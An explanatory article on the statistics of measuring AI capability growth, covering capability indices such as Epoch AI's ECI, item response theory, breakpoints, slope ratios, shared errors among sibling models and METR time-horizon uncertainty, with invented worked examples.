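# Estimating AI capability growth from a few models trained at about the same time

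## What is being estimated, and from which models

The growth of AI capabilities is the improvement over time in what AI models can do. Researchers usually measure it by collecting test results for successive models, combining them into one score per model and fitting a trend to the scores. Forecasts of next year's models rely heavily on such trends. If the trend steepens, that could be an early sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

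The score is a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) compares it to a chess player's Elo rating. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has its own version, the AECI, based partly on internal benchmarks. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

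Much of the current argument about growth stems from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Whether that is right depends on what exactly has doubled and how much we can learn about it from a few models.

### Level, growth rate, change and cause

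A model's level is its index. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, plus or minus about three points. The growth rate is the slope of the index against time, in points per year. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Inferring a capability's growth rate from its current level is usually a mistake. *Straight lines on graphs*, by the METR researcher joelbkr, cites measurements by two colleagues in which AI was much worse at operating computers by sight than at other kinds of task, but improved at a very similar rate.

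Acceleration is an increase in the growth rate, so a developer that gains 14 points every year for five years is growing fast but not accelerating. To detect acceleration, one needs a growth rate from before the suspected change (the baseline) and one from after it. The slope ratio is the later rate divided by the baseline, so a ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. Epoch AI gives rates of about 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The ratio between these rates is a little over 2. In a separate analysis of the same index, Epoch AI placed the change in April 2024 and found growth 90% faster afterwards, a ratio of 1.9.

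The slope of a capability trend gives almost no information about its cause. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, in the system card (a safety and capability report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, that its own trend had bent upward. Anthropic added that the slope alone could not explain the bend, interviewed the people involved, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Seven months later METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, a figure quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought that AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. It also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, according to passages that thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI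 is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI).

These verdicts need not conflict, since they cover different months. Both came from interviews, staff surveys and records of computing power, not from the slope. From the start, METR asked separately whether growth had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

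Even a real bend in the scores can have a mundane cause. Many people credit reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for an apparent speed-up around 2024 in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. joelbkr is sceptical and suggests other possible explanations. The tasks in the test may have come to resemble the tasks that developers train on, in which case the progress is genuine but narrower than it looks. The harder tasks in the test may also happen to suit AI. Or the apparent speed-up may be luck, since METR had only about 20 effective data points.

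### Six invented models

The vocabulary is easier to learn from an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose one developer finishes a new best model every six months, and six of these models have the invented scores below.

| Model | Years since model A | Index | Height of trend line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 99 | +1 |
| B | 0.5 | 106 | 105 | +1 |
| C | 1.0 | 110 | 111 | −1 |
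| D | 1.5 | 115 | 117 | −2 |
| E | 2.0 | 121 | 123 | −2 |
| F | 2.5 | 132 | 129 | +3 |

The trend line starts at 99 and rises 12 points a year. This slope is the estimate of the growth rate. A residual is a model's actual score minus the height of the line on that model's date, so F, which scored 132 when the line was at 129, has a residual of +3. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals (here 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 20). Real residuals are about this size. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, Epoch AI's line was at roughly 152.4, and the model scored 150.3, about two points lower.

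For these six models, the estimated slope is 12 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 15. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for the scatter of the points. If an analyst repeated the exercise on many new sets of models and built an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true growth rate. This holds only if each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others'.

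The residuals also have a pattern. They start positive, go negative and jump at the end, as expected if the true path bends upward and the fitted line is straight. To test for a bend, the analyst chooses a breakpoint, a date at which the trend may change its slope or its level. With the breakpoint at D, the analyst fits one line to A through D and another to D through F, and estimated growth rises from 9.8 to 17 points a year, a slope ratio of 1.7. With the breakpoint at E, the same scores give a rise from 10.2 to 22 points a year, a ratio of 2.2. The later line then passes through only two models, so it fits them exactly and leaves no residuals for judging its error.

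The choice of breakpoint also matters with real data. Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Any single breakpoint is also a simplification, since Ho and colleagues point out that a real acceleration might come on gradually and have no single starting date.

### Why there are so few models

Epoch AI's table held more than 200 models in September 2026. Its trend line for reasoning models rests on 13 of them.

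The rest drop out because the line tracks only frontier models, those that scored higher on release than every earlier model in the group. This rule makes sense because developers also release small, cheap models, whose scores depend on how much the developer was willing to spend and show little about the best it could do. But the rule leaves few data points, especially for a single company, because large training runs take months and a great deal of money, and a developer completes only a handful in a year. Between May 2025 and July 2026 the table has thirteen Anthropic models, of which eight beat every earlier Anthropic model in it. Claude Sonnet 5 is one of the five that did not, so it adds nothing to a frontier trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model calls it the most capable of its class but says it does not advance the company's frontier. Anthropic applies the same rule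 to its own index and counts each model only at its best setting. The company acknowledged in April 2026 that this leaves a small number of data points.

The remaining models are often released in groups. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, which scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025. Some models are even more closely related, because developers commonly do the longest and most expensive part of training once, to produce a base model, and then adapt it into several products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one new model.

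A cohort is a set of models trained at about the same time. Its members often share data, methods or a base model, and may come from one developer or several.

A large cohort gives a good picture of the level at one moment. It gives a poor picture of growth, for much the same reason that measuring a child ten times in one afternoon pins down the child's height and leaves the speed of growth unknown. July 2026 is a fair example. Epoch AI lists twelve models released that month, by eight developers, with scores from 145 to 162. At 14 points a year the frontier rises by a little over one point in a month. Nobody could pick out a movement of one point among models that differ from each other by as much as sixteen, and whatever slope appeared would mostly reflect which developer happened to release early in the month and which late. (None of the twelve beat Claude Fable 5, so the frontier trend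 gained no points from them at all.)

A cohort helps to fix one end of a longer line, but much less than one might expect from the number of models. Suppose the invented developer also sells model F under three other names, each scoring 132, and an analyst enters all four in the fit as separate models. The slope rises from 12 to 13 and the confidence interval shrinks from 9–15 to about 11–15, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the developer's progress. The formula counts one model four times because it assumes that each entry deviates from the line independently.

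Models built on the same base model are not exact copies, so each adds a little information. But averaging their results cannot remove an error they all share. If the base model's training data resembled the benchmarks, every model built on it gets the same lift, and ten of them will give similar estimates that are all too high.

### Which date to use

Each model has at least two dates, one when its training ended and one when the developer released it. The end of training is the better date for measuring growth, since that is roughly when the model gained the capability. Release comes later, after testing and commercial decisions. Most analysts use release dates anyway, because developers seldom publish when training ended. Even a release date can be a matter of choice. For example, Epoch AI lists the version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023 under 25 January 2024.

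If every model were released three months after training, using release dates instead of training dates would move the whole line three months to the right without changing its slope. The slope can change when the delay is longer for one model than for the others.

Suppose the developer of the six invented models holds back F alone for three months of extra safety tests, which moves its release date from 2.5 to 2.75 years. The slope through all six models falls only from 12 to 11.3 points a year. But the growth rate after a breakpoint at E falls from 22 points a year to 14.7, because the same 11 points now take nine months instead of six. The slope ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.4, so progress that more than doubled in speed looks like a modest acceleration. Careless dating therefore distorts a slope ratio that depends on the last two or three models much more than it distorts an overall growth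 rate.

The error can also make a developer appear to accelerate when its research has not sped up. This happens when the developer shortens its testing period, or when the chart uses release dates for its older models and training dates for its newest.

Some of the Anthropic models that matter most had no release date when METR made its assessment, so a chart of releases would omit them. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

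Better dates and more models would both help, but the method would still judge whether a model is ahead of schedule by comparing it with a trend line fitted partly to that model. Model F is 3 points above the line fitted to all six models, but 6.3 points above the line fitted to the first five and extended to F's date. Including F in the fit therefore hides about half of its departure from the earlier trend.

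## Putting the models on one scale

A real change can also disappear when an analyst turns benchmark scores into an index, before anyone fits a trend line. The analyst must estimate benchmark difficulty and model ability from the same scores, and so can mistake a real gain in the models for a change in benchmark difficulty.

Analysts need an index because no single benchmark stays useful for long. If two models both score 0%, or both score 100%, the benchmark can't show which is better, as Epoch AI points out. In February 2023 Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and less than three weeks later GPT-4 scored 92%, according to figures from Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, but GPT-5 scored 87% on it in August 2025.

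### From scores to an index

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its core comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The score that model m should get on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. As capability rises, the predicted score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. The slope a_b sets how steep the middle is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

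Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so the analyst estimates them together from the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, and estimated 253 numbers from them. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted them to shrink the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A model's estimated capability rises if it does well on difficult tests, and a test's estimated difficulty rises if capable models do badly on it. This is circular, but no more so than chess ratings, where a player's rating depends on the ratings of the players they beat.

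The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so somebody has to choose them. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between them enters the formula. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves every prediction the same. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale so that those two models are at 130 and 150. One of the paper's units is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, and its frontier growth rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The choice of scale doesn't affect a slope ratio, because it multiplies the growth rates before and after a change by the same factor.

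The current version of the ECI is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for each quantity instead of one best value. The calculation starts from priors, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. The program then draws thousands of sets of values for all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, favoring sets that fit the scores better. A model's ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI lets some benchmarks be noisier than others and assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the scale does not have a built-in assumption that later models are better.

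These intervals can be a few points wide. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The two reference models have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

The models' ratings share errors, which an interval for one model cannot show. If the estimated difficulty of a hard new benchmark is too high, every model whose rating depends on that benchmark will be rated too high. To estimate the uncertainty of a growth rate, an analyst should therefore calculate the rate in each draw and look at the spread. Treating the published intervals as independent errors would ignore the errors that the models share.

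### When new models take only new tests

The freedom to add a constant is harmless as long as shared tests connect all the models. Suppose instead that last year's two models scored 27% and 50% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 110. With a slope of 0.1, that puts them at 100 and 110. This year's two models skipped the old benchmark and scored 50% and 73% on a new one with the same slope. Without a test that connects the two pairs, we can't work out from these scores how much better this year's models are.

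| | If the new benchmark's difficulty is 120 | If it is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the new models | 120 and 130 | 130 and 140 |
| Average gain over the old models | 20 | 30 |
| Predicted scores on the new benchmark | 50% and 73% | 50% and 73% |
| Predicted scores on the old benchmark (difficulty 110) | 73% and 88% | 88% and 95% |
| Predicted scores on a very easy benchmark (difficulty 80) | 98.2% and 99.3% | 99.3% and 99.8% |

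The two columns agree exactly on the tests that the models took. If some common cause gave all of this year's models an extra ten points, their scores would look the same as if there had been no extra gain and the new test were ten points easier. This is the simplest form of absorption. Adding more models from the same cohort would not help, because their scores would have the same ambiguity.

In practice, the slope of the new benchmark is also unknown. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the two new models would be 20 points apart instead of 10, so even the growth within the new cohort is uncertain. Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 does not help place models on the scale if they share no tests with those two, directly or through other models.

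The problem may not be visible in the software's output. The least-squares fit that Ho and colleagues used includes a small penalty on large values, so it still returns a single answer, but that answer comes from the penalty rather than from evidence. A Bayesian fit with flat priors should return a very wide interval for the new models, which is at least a warning.

A linking benchmark, taken by models from both years, solves this problem. If this year's models score 73% and 88% on the old test, the average gain was 20 points on the common scale; if they score 88% and 95%, it was 30. Giving the new test to last year's models also works. The stronger of them should score 27% if the test's difficulty is 120 and 12% if it is 130. Real scores are noisy, and an error in a single link shifts the estimates for all the new models up or down together, so it is better to use several links.

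A saturated benchmark is a much weaker link. On the very easy benchmark in the table's last row, the two possibilities differ by about one percentage point for one new model and half a point for the other, or about two questions and one question on a 200-question test. If the scatter is five percentage points for a model that scores 50%, then under Epoch AI's noise formula one such score places the model on the scale with a standard error of 2 points. A score of 98% places it with a standard error of about 7.5 points.

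Mistakes in the answer key make this worse because they bias capability estimates downward. If 1% of the easy benchmark's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 99%, which the formula converts to a capability of 126 however good the model is. Using a saturated benchmark like this to link new models to the scale therefore underestimates their gain.

Links between real benchmarks can be this weak. In scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to September 2025, no model has a result on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Five models have results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and all five scored at least 82% on the first and at most 7% on the second, so the only direct link between the two tests comes from the flat part of both curves. The full index has dozens of other benchmarks to fill such gaps, but Anthropic's own index, which overlaps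 little with public data, has fewer.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. This rule excludes models that have only uninformative scores, but a model could satisfy it with four new benchmarks that do not link it to earlier models. Ho and colleagues' simulated test of acceleration detection does not address this danger either, because each simulated model is scored on a random quarter of all the benchmarks, old and new.

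### Other ways to bend the line

A shortage of hard tests flattens the trend, because once the best models score near 100% on everything, further improvement hardly changes their scores. Adding very hard benchmarks helps, but at first nearly every model does badly on them, so their difficulty is uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates that difficulty. The first model to make progress on such a benchmark may then be rated too highly. Later results can correct the mistake because Epoch AI refits everything together, which it notes can slightly shift a model's value even when the model's scores haven't changed. A bend in the trend that depends on the newest models is therefore more provisional than one from two years earlier.

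People also write new benchmarks to separate the current models, and they tend to write them about whatever those models have just become good at. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that this could explain why the ECI accelerated around 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with a wave of benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. If more of the tests measure what the new models are best at, the index rises faster even when the models' broader ability does not.

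Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and there are innocent explanations. The newer benchmarks may simply separate models better, in which case the fit handles them correctly. Their slopes may also look steeper because most of the tested models score near 150, which leaves the older, easier benchmarks with little data on the steep part of their curves. Or reasoning may be a large part of what people mean by capability at this level, in which case tests should emphasize it.

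Some evidence suggests that the overall growth rate does not depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the index. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all of them, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. But random removal does little to reveal a bias common to most benchmarks. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this point with a guess that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth about three independent ones.

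Developers can also tune their models to particular tests. Tuning that increases over time looks like faster progress, while a fixed amount raises every model equally and doesn't change the growth rate. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers report in their publicity with benchmarks they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences as large (the average p-value was 0.22). This is reassuring about large tuning effects, but an effect of a few months is still possible and would matter when a slope ratio depends on three or four models.

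### Several skills, one number

A single index makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the scores on one benchmark and the scores on another, and 0.68 when the two tested different kinds of skill. Epoch AI cautions in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that part of the correlation arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Researchers have also disagreed about how many abilities underlie the scores. According to *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found three and another found one.

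In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation in scores. One general combination accounted for about half. The next was only borderline significant, but it showed a recognisable pattern of high scores on agentic tasks (where a model works through many steps with tools) and low scores on vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

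This matters more for measuring Anthropic's growth than its statistical size suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that tests recognising places from images. If benchmark makers add many agentic coding tests in a given year, Claude models will rise on the index relative to other models and to their own past.

The same Epoch AI article discusses why the general factor exists. One deep ability may drive everything, or developers may pay to improve many unrelated skills at once. If the second explanation is right, a developer that moves its effort from one skill to another could change the slope of its own line on the index without becoming any better or worse at research.

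Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering, but it rescales both to rise at the same overall pace as its general index (*Domain-specific ECI*). They can therefore show that a model is unusually good at maths for its level, but not that models have improved faster at maths than at coding over the years.

A version built in 2026 has four skill axes, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of model and test, and repeated runs gave different answers until they added assumptions. One assumption was that each release in a family of models probably improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. This is sensible for filling in missing scores, but it also builds expected growth into the scale, so anyone who measures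 growth on that scale will partly be measuring the assumption.

### Does a point always mean the same amount?

The claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that an ECI point is the same amount of capability at 120 as at 160, just as a degree Celsius is the same step in temperature anywhere on the scale. Lewis denies that capability has such a unit. The ECI's spacing comes from the S-curve. On every benchmark, the curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%, but we can't tell from the scores whether these are equal gains in ability.

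The algebra supports Lewis. Define a new capability C′ = 2^(C/5), which doubles every five points, and convert difficulty to D′ in the same way. The formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (D′/C′)^k), where k is about 7.2 times the old slope.

Every predicted score is unchanged, but a model line that gained a steady 14 points a year on the ECI now multiplies its capability by seven each year, so its yearly gain keeps growing. This alternative scale is plausible. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures task length, so steady growth in points would mean exponential growth in hours.

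A natural unit for the length of a task need not be a natural unit for capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* treats time horizons more leniently than test scores because hours look like the more natural unit. In reply, Lewis compares two Claude models, Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept.

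The index also sometimes conflicts with intuition. Many people thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but by Ho and colleagues' method the later step was possibly twice as large as the earlier one. They suggested that the early data were sparse, and that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller. Lewis thinks the relative sizes are mostly a product of the modelling assumptions.

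Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear in the sense that a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Ho and colleagues gave this position some support by showing that the fit does not depend on one particular curve. They replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. However, the data do not determine which curve is right, and the size of a given gain depends on the curve. Lewis grants that swapping one curve for another on all benchmarks would not change the broad picture. The more doubtful assumption is that all benchmarks share one shape, because a gradual change of shape from easier tests to harder ones could turn a straight trend into a bent one.

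Another, more practical reply came from a reader of the Y-axis essay, who asked whether a warped scale does any harm if trends on it have stayed straight so far. If the index has risen steadily for years, a sudden departure from that trend is informative, whatever the unit. This is a good argument for using the ECI to forecast and to warn of sudden changes, but a weaker one for claiming that the speed of progress has doubled, because the straightness depends partly on people continuing to write benchmarks as they did before.

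Another reader proposed an Elo system, which treats every benchmark as a set of contests between pairs of models and counts only who wins. Its unit has a clear meaning, the odds of beating another model, but it ignores the size of each win. Lewis objects that outscoring other models on coding tests is not the same as being good at software engineering, whereas winning at chess is nearly the same as being good at chess.

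Some conclusions don't require a unit of capability, because they are the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. These include which model is better, how many months one developer trails another, and how fast two developers covered the same range of capability relative to each other. If developer X took a year to get from the level of GPT-5 to the level of Claude Fable 5 and developer Y took two, X was twice as fast over that range on every such scale.

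A single developer's slope ratio is harder to defend, because its models cover different parts of the scale before and after the change. Suppose they gain 10 points in the year before they reach 120 and 20 points in the year after, a slope ratio of 2. If the true value of a point rises gradually along the scale, so that a point at 170 is worth twice as much as a point at 120, the ratio becomes 2.5. If the value falls gradually, so that a point at 170 is worth half as much, the ratio becomes 1.6. With only three months on either side of the change, the same two distortions give 2.1 and 1.9, because the models span less of the scale. A smooth change of scale does not affect the ratio right at a sharp bend, but an analyst with two models a year cannot measure growth over three months. Even a short window does not help if the tests changed at the same capability level as the trend, which Lewis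 suspects happened in 2024.

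## How precisely a few models fix a growth rate

Even if everyone accepted the scale, some models would land above the trend and some below it, because a training run went well or badly, the tests happened to suit them, or the developer released them early or late. These deviations largely cancel over many models and several years, but over a few months they can easily be bigger than the change an analyst is looking for.

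### The error of a slope

The standard error of an estimate measures how far off it is likely to be. If errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the estimate lands within one standard error of the truth about two times in three, and within two standard errors about 19 times in 20. For the slope of a line fitted by least squares, the formula is

standard error = s / √( Σ(t − t̄)² )

Here s is the typical distance between a model and the line, in index points. The analyst calculates it by adding up the squared residuals, dividing by the number of models minus two, and taking the square root. For the six invented models, this gives √(20/4), or 2.2 points. A model's date in years is t, the average date is t̄, and Σ adds up the models' squared distances from the average date. More scatter makes the error larger, and a wider spread of dates makes it smaller.

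Suppose s is 2 points and a developer releases three models evenly spaced over three months. Their distances from the average date are −0.125, 0 and 0.125 years. The squares of these distances add up to 0.031, the square root of that is 0.177, and 2 divided by 0.177 gives an error of about 11 points a year, compared with the frontier's overall gain of about 14 points a year. With eight models spread evenly over two years, the squares add up to 3.43 and the error falls to 1.1 points a year.

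| Models, evenly spaced | Standard error (points a year) | 95% range around an estimate of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 over three months | 11.3 | −8 to 36 |
| 4 over six months | 5.4 | 3 to 25 |
| 5 over one year | 2.5 | 9 to 19 |
| 8 over two years | 1.1 | 12 to 16 |
| 12 over three years | 0.6 | 13 to 15 |

Most of the improvement comes from spreading the models over a longer period. Doubling the period halves the error, whereas doubling the number of models in the same period cuts it by less than a third. To bring the error down to 1.1 within three months, the developer would have to release about 650 models. The error over two years would be smallest, at 0.7, if four of the eight models came at the very start and four at the very end, but then there would be no models in the middle to show whether growth followed a straight line.

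The ranges in the table treat the scatter, s, as known. Usually the analyst has to estimate it from the same models, and fitting a line to three models leaves only one degree of freedom for that estimate. The correct 95% range then extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimated growth rate instead of two, or about 144 points a year each way, which is too wide to be useful. With eight models the multiplier is 2.4. An analyst with only three or four models therefore has to estimate s from other models, such as the developer's earlier ones or other companies', and that estimate may not apply to the models being studied.

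Even a large dataset leaves the growth rate fairly uncertain. Ho and colleagues used the whole industry's frontier models, and their 95% interval for the frontier growth rate was 0.45 to 0.67 units (about 11 to 16 ECI points) a year.

### Models that share their errors

The formula treats each model's distance from the line as a separate piece of luck. Models in one cohort often share their luck, and the correlation r expresses how much of it. If r is 0, the errors of any two models in the cohort are unrelated; if r is 1, they are identical. For the cohort's average level, n such models carry as much information as

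effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Four models with r = 0.8 count as 4/3.4, or about 1.2. If each has an error of 2 points, their average has an error of 1.8, where four independent models would have brought it down to 1. Adding more relatives hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. A hundred models with r = 0.8 count as 1.25.

The value of r is mostly a guess. One could estimate it by comparing how much sibling models differ from each other with how much whole families differ from the trend, but developers also make siblings different on purpose. For instance, the highest- and lowest-scoring of OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.6 are almost five ECI points apart, and we can infer little from that gap about how their errors are related.

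Estimating a growth rate requires comparing cohorts, because the models within one are only weeks apart, too close together to give a usable slope. If all the models in a cohort score 2 points too high, that shared error cancels when one model is subtracted from another in the same cohort, but not when two cohorts are compared. If each cohort has its own shared error of typically 2 points, the difference between two cohorts has an error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The error in the growth rate is then at least 2.8 points a year if the cohorts are a year apart, or 5.7 if they are six months apart, however many models each cohort holds. Five cohorts at six-month intervals would reduce the error to about 1.3 points a year.

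An analyst can't see this in the residuals. Suppose each of the two cohorts has ten models, and each model has its own error of 1 point in addition to the 2-point error its cohort shares. The fitted line passes through the mean of each cohort whatever the shared errors are, so the models scatter around it by only 1 point. An analyst who puts s = 1 and n = 20 into the formula gets a standard error of 0.45 points a year, but the true figure is about 2.9.

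METR's measurements of time horizons include shared errors that cancel and shared errors that don't. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Every model is tested on tasks from the same collection, so a mistake about those tasks affects many models at once. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual programmers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation, because the errors shifted the horizons of old and new models together.

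When METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so estimated growth was about a quarter faster, though the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A statistical correction in March 2026 had the opposite effect, cutting the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changing earlier ones less (METR, 2026).

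A shared error therefore distorts a growth rate mainly if it changed between the early models and the late ones. One such change would be hard to rule out, because most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated human times, and only the newest models can do many of those tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the limits of its method that a consistent mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's stronger programmers may also have attempted the harder tasks, which the public data can neither confirm nor rule out.

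### Dividing one slope by another

A slope ratio contains the errors of two growth rates. If the two estimates are independent, the ratio's percentage error is approximately the square root of the sum of their squared percentage errors.

Suppose a developer's eight models over two years gain 15 points a year, and its next four models, over six months, gain 30. The errors are 1.1 and 5.4 points a year, or 7% and 18% of the rates. Together they make 19%. The slope ratio is therefore 2 with a standard error of about 0.39, and its 95% range runs from roughly 1.2 to 2.8. Progress may have sped up by a fifth, or it may have nearly tripled. (METR's interval for Anthropic, which The Indian Express quotes, is 1.5 to 2.8.)

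Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the four later models. Even if the analyst knew the baseline exactly, the range would still be about 1.3 to 2.7, so adding more old models would help little. Waiting would help much more. If the developer keeps up the same pace for another six months, the later period will have seven models over a year, and the range will shrink to about 1.6 to 2.4.

An analyst can also narrow the range by assuming that the developer's level did not jump at the breakpoint. The calculation above allows a jump, because the later line can start at any height. If the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, the eight earlier models help to fix where the later line starts. With later models two, four, six and eight months after the last earlier one, the range narrows to about 1.4 to 2.6. But if the level did jump, say because a single model was much larger than the ones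 before it, the narrower range is not justified.

All of these ranges are also calculated as if the breakpoint had been chosen before anyone looked at the scores. An analyst might choose it in advance if the developer had adopted a new training method on a known date. More often, the analyst tries several dates, or has a program try them all, and keeps the one that fits best. That date tends to be the one where random variation in the scores looks most like a change in growth rate.

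Choosing the breakpoint date from the data widens the true uncertainty, because each plausible date has its own slope ratio and its own range. The six invented models gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.2 from breakpoints only six months apart. It also makes false discoveries more common. If growth has been steady all along, a standard test at one fixed date will find a bend by mistake 5% of the time. With five independent tests, at least one would do so 23% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their models, so the real figure for five of them lies between 5% and 23%. Late breakpoints are especially unreliable, since the second line then rests on two or three models and can tilt steeply without making the overall fit much worse.

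One way to handle this is to simulate many histories with no bend, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a ratio at least as large as the one found in the real data.

### Noise in the tests

Whether a scatter of 2 points is realistic depends partly on the error from the tests themselves, which METR has examined more thoroughly than most. To get an interval for a model's time horizon, METR randomly resamples the task families, the tasks within them, and the model's attempts at each task, then recalculates the horizon. It does this many times and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. In version 1.1 of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, roughly a factor of two each way. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly five ECI points, so this interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points.

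The intervals were much wider for the next generation of models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66. By the same rule, that range is 18 ECI points wide, which is more than a year of frontier growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the width to the model having nearly saturated the test, which has few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those are guesses. When a model solves the hardest tasks available, there is little evidence left to set an upper limit on its ability. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

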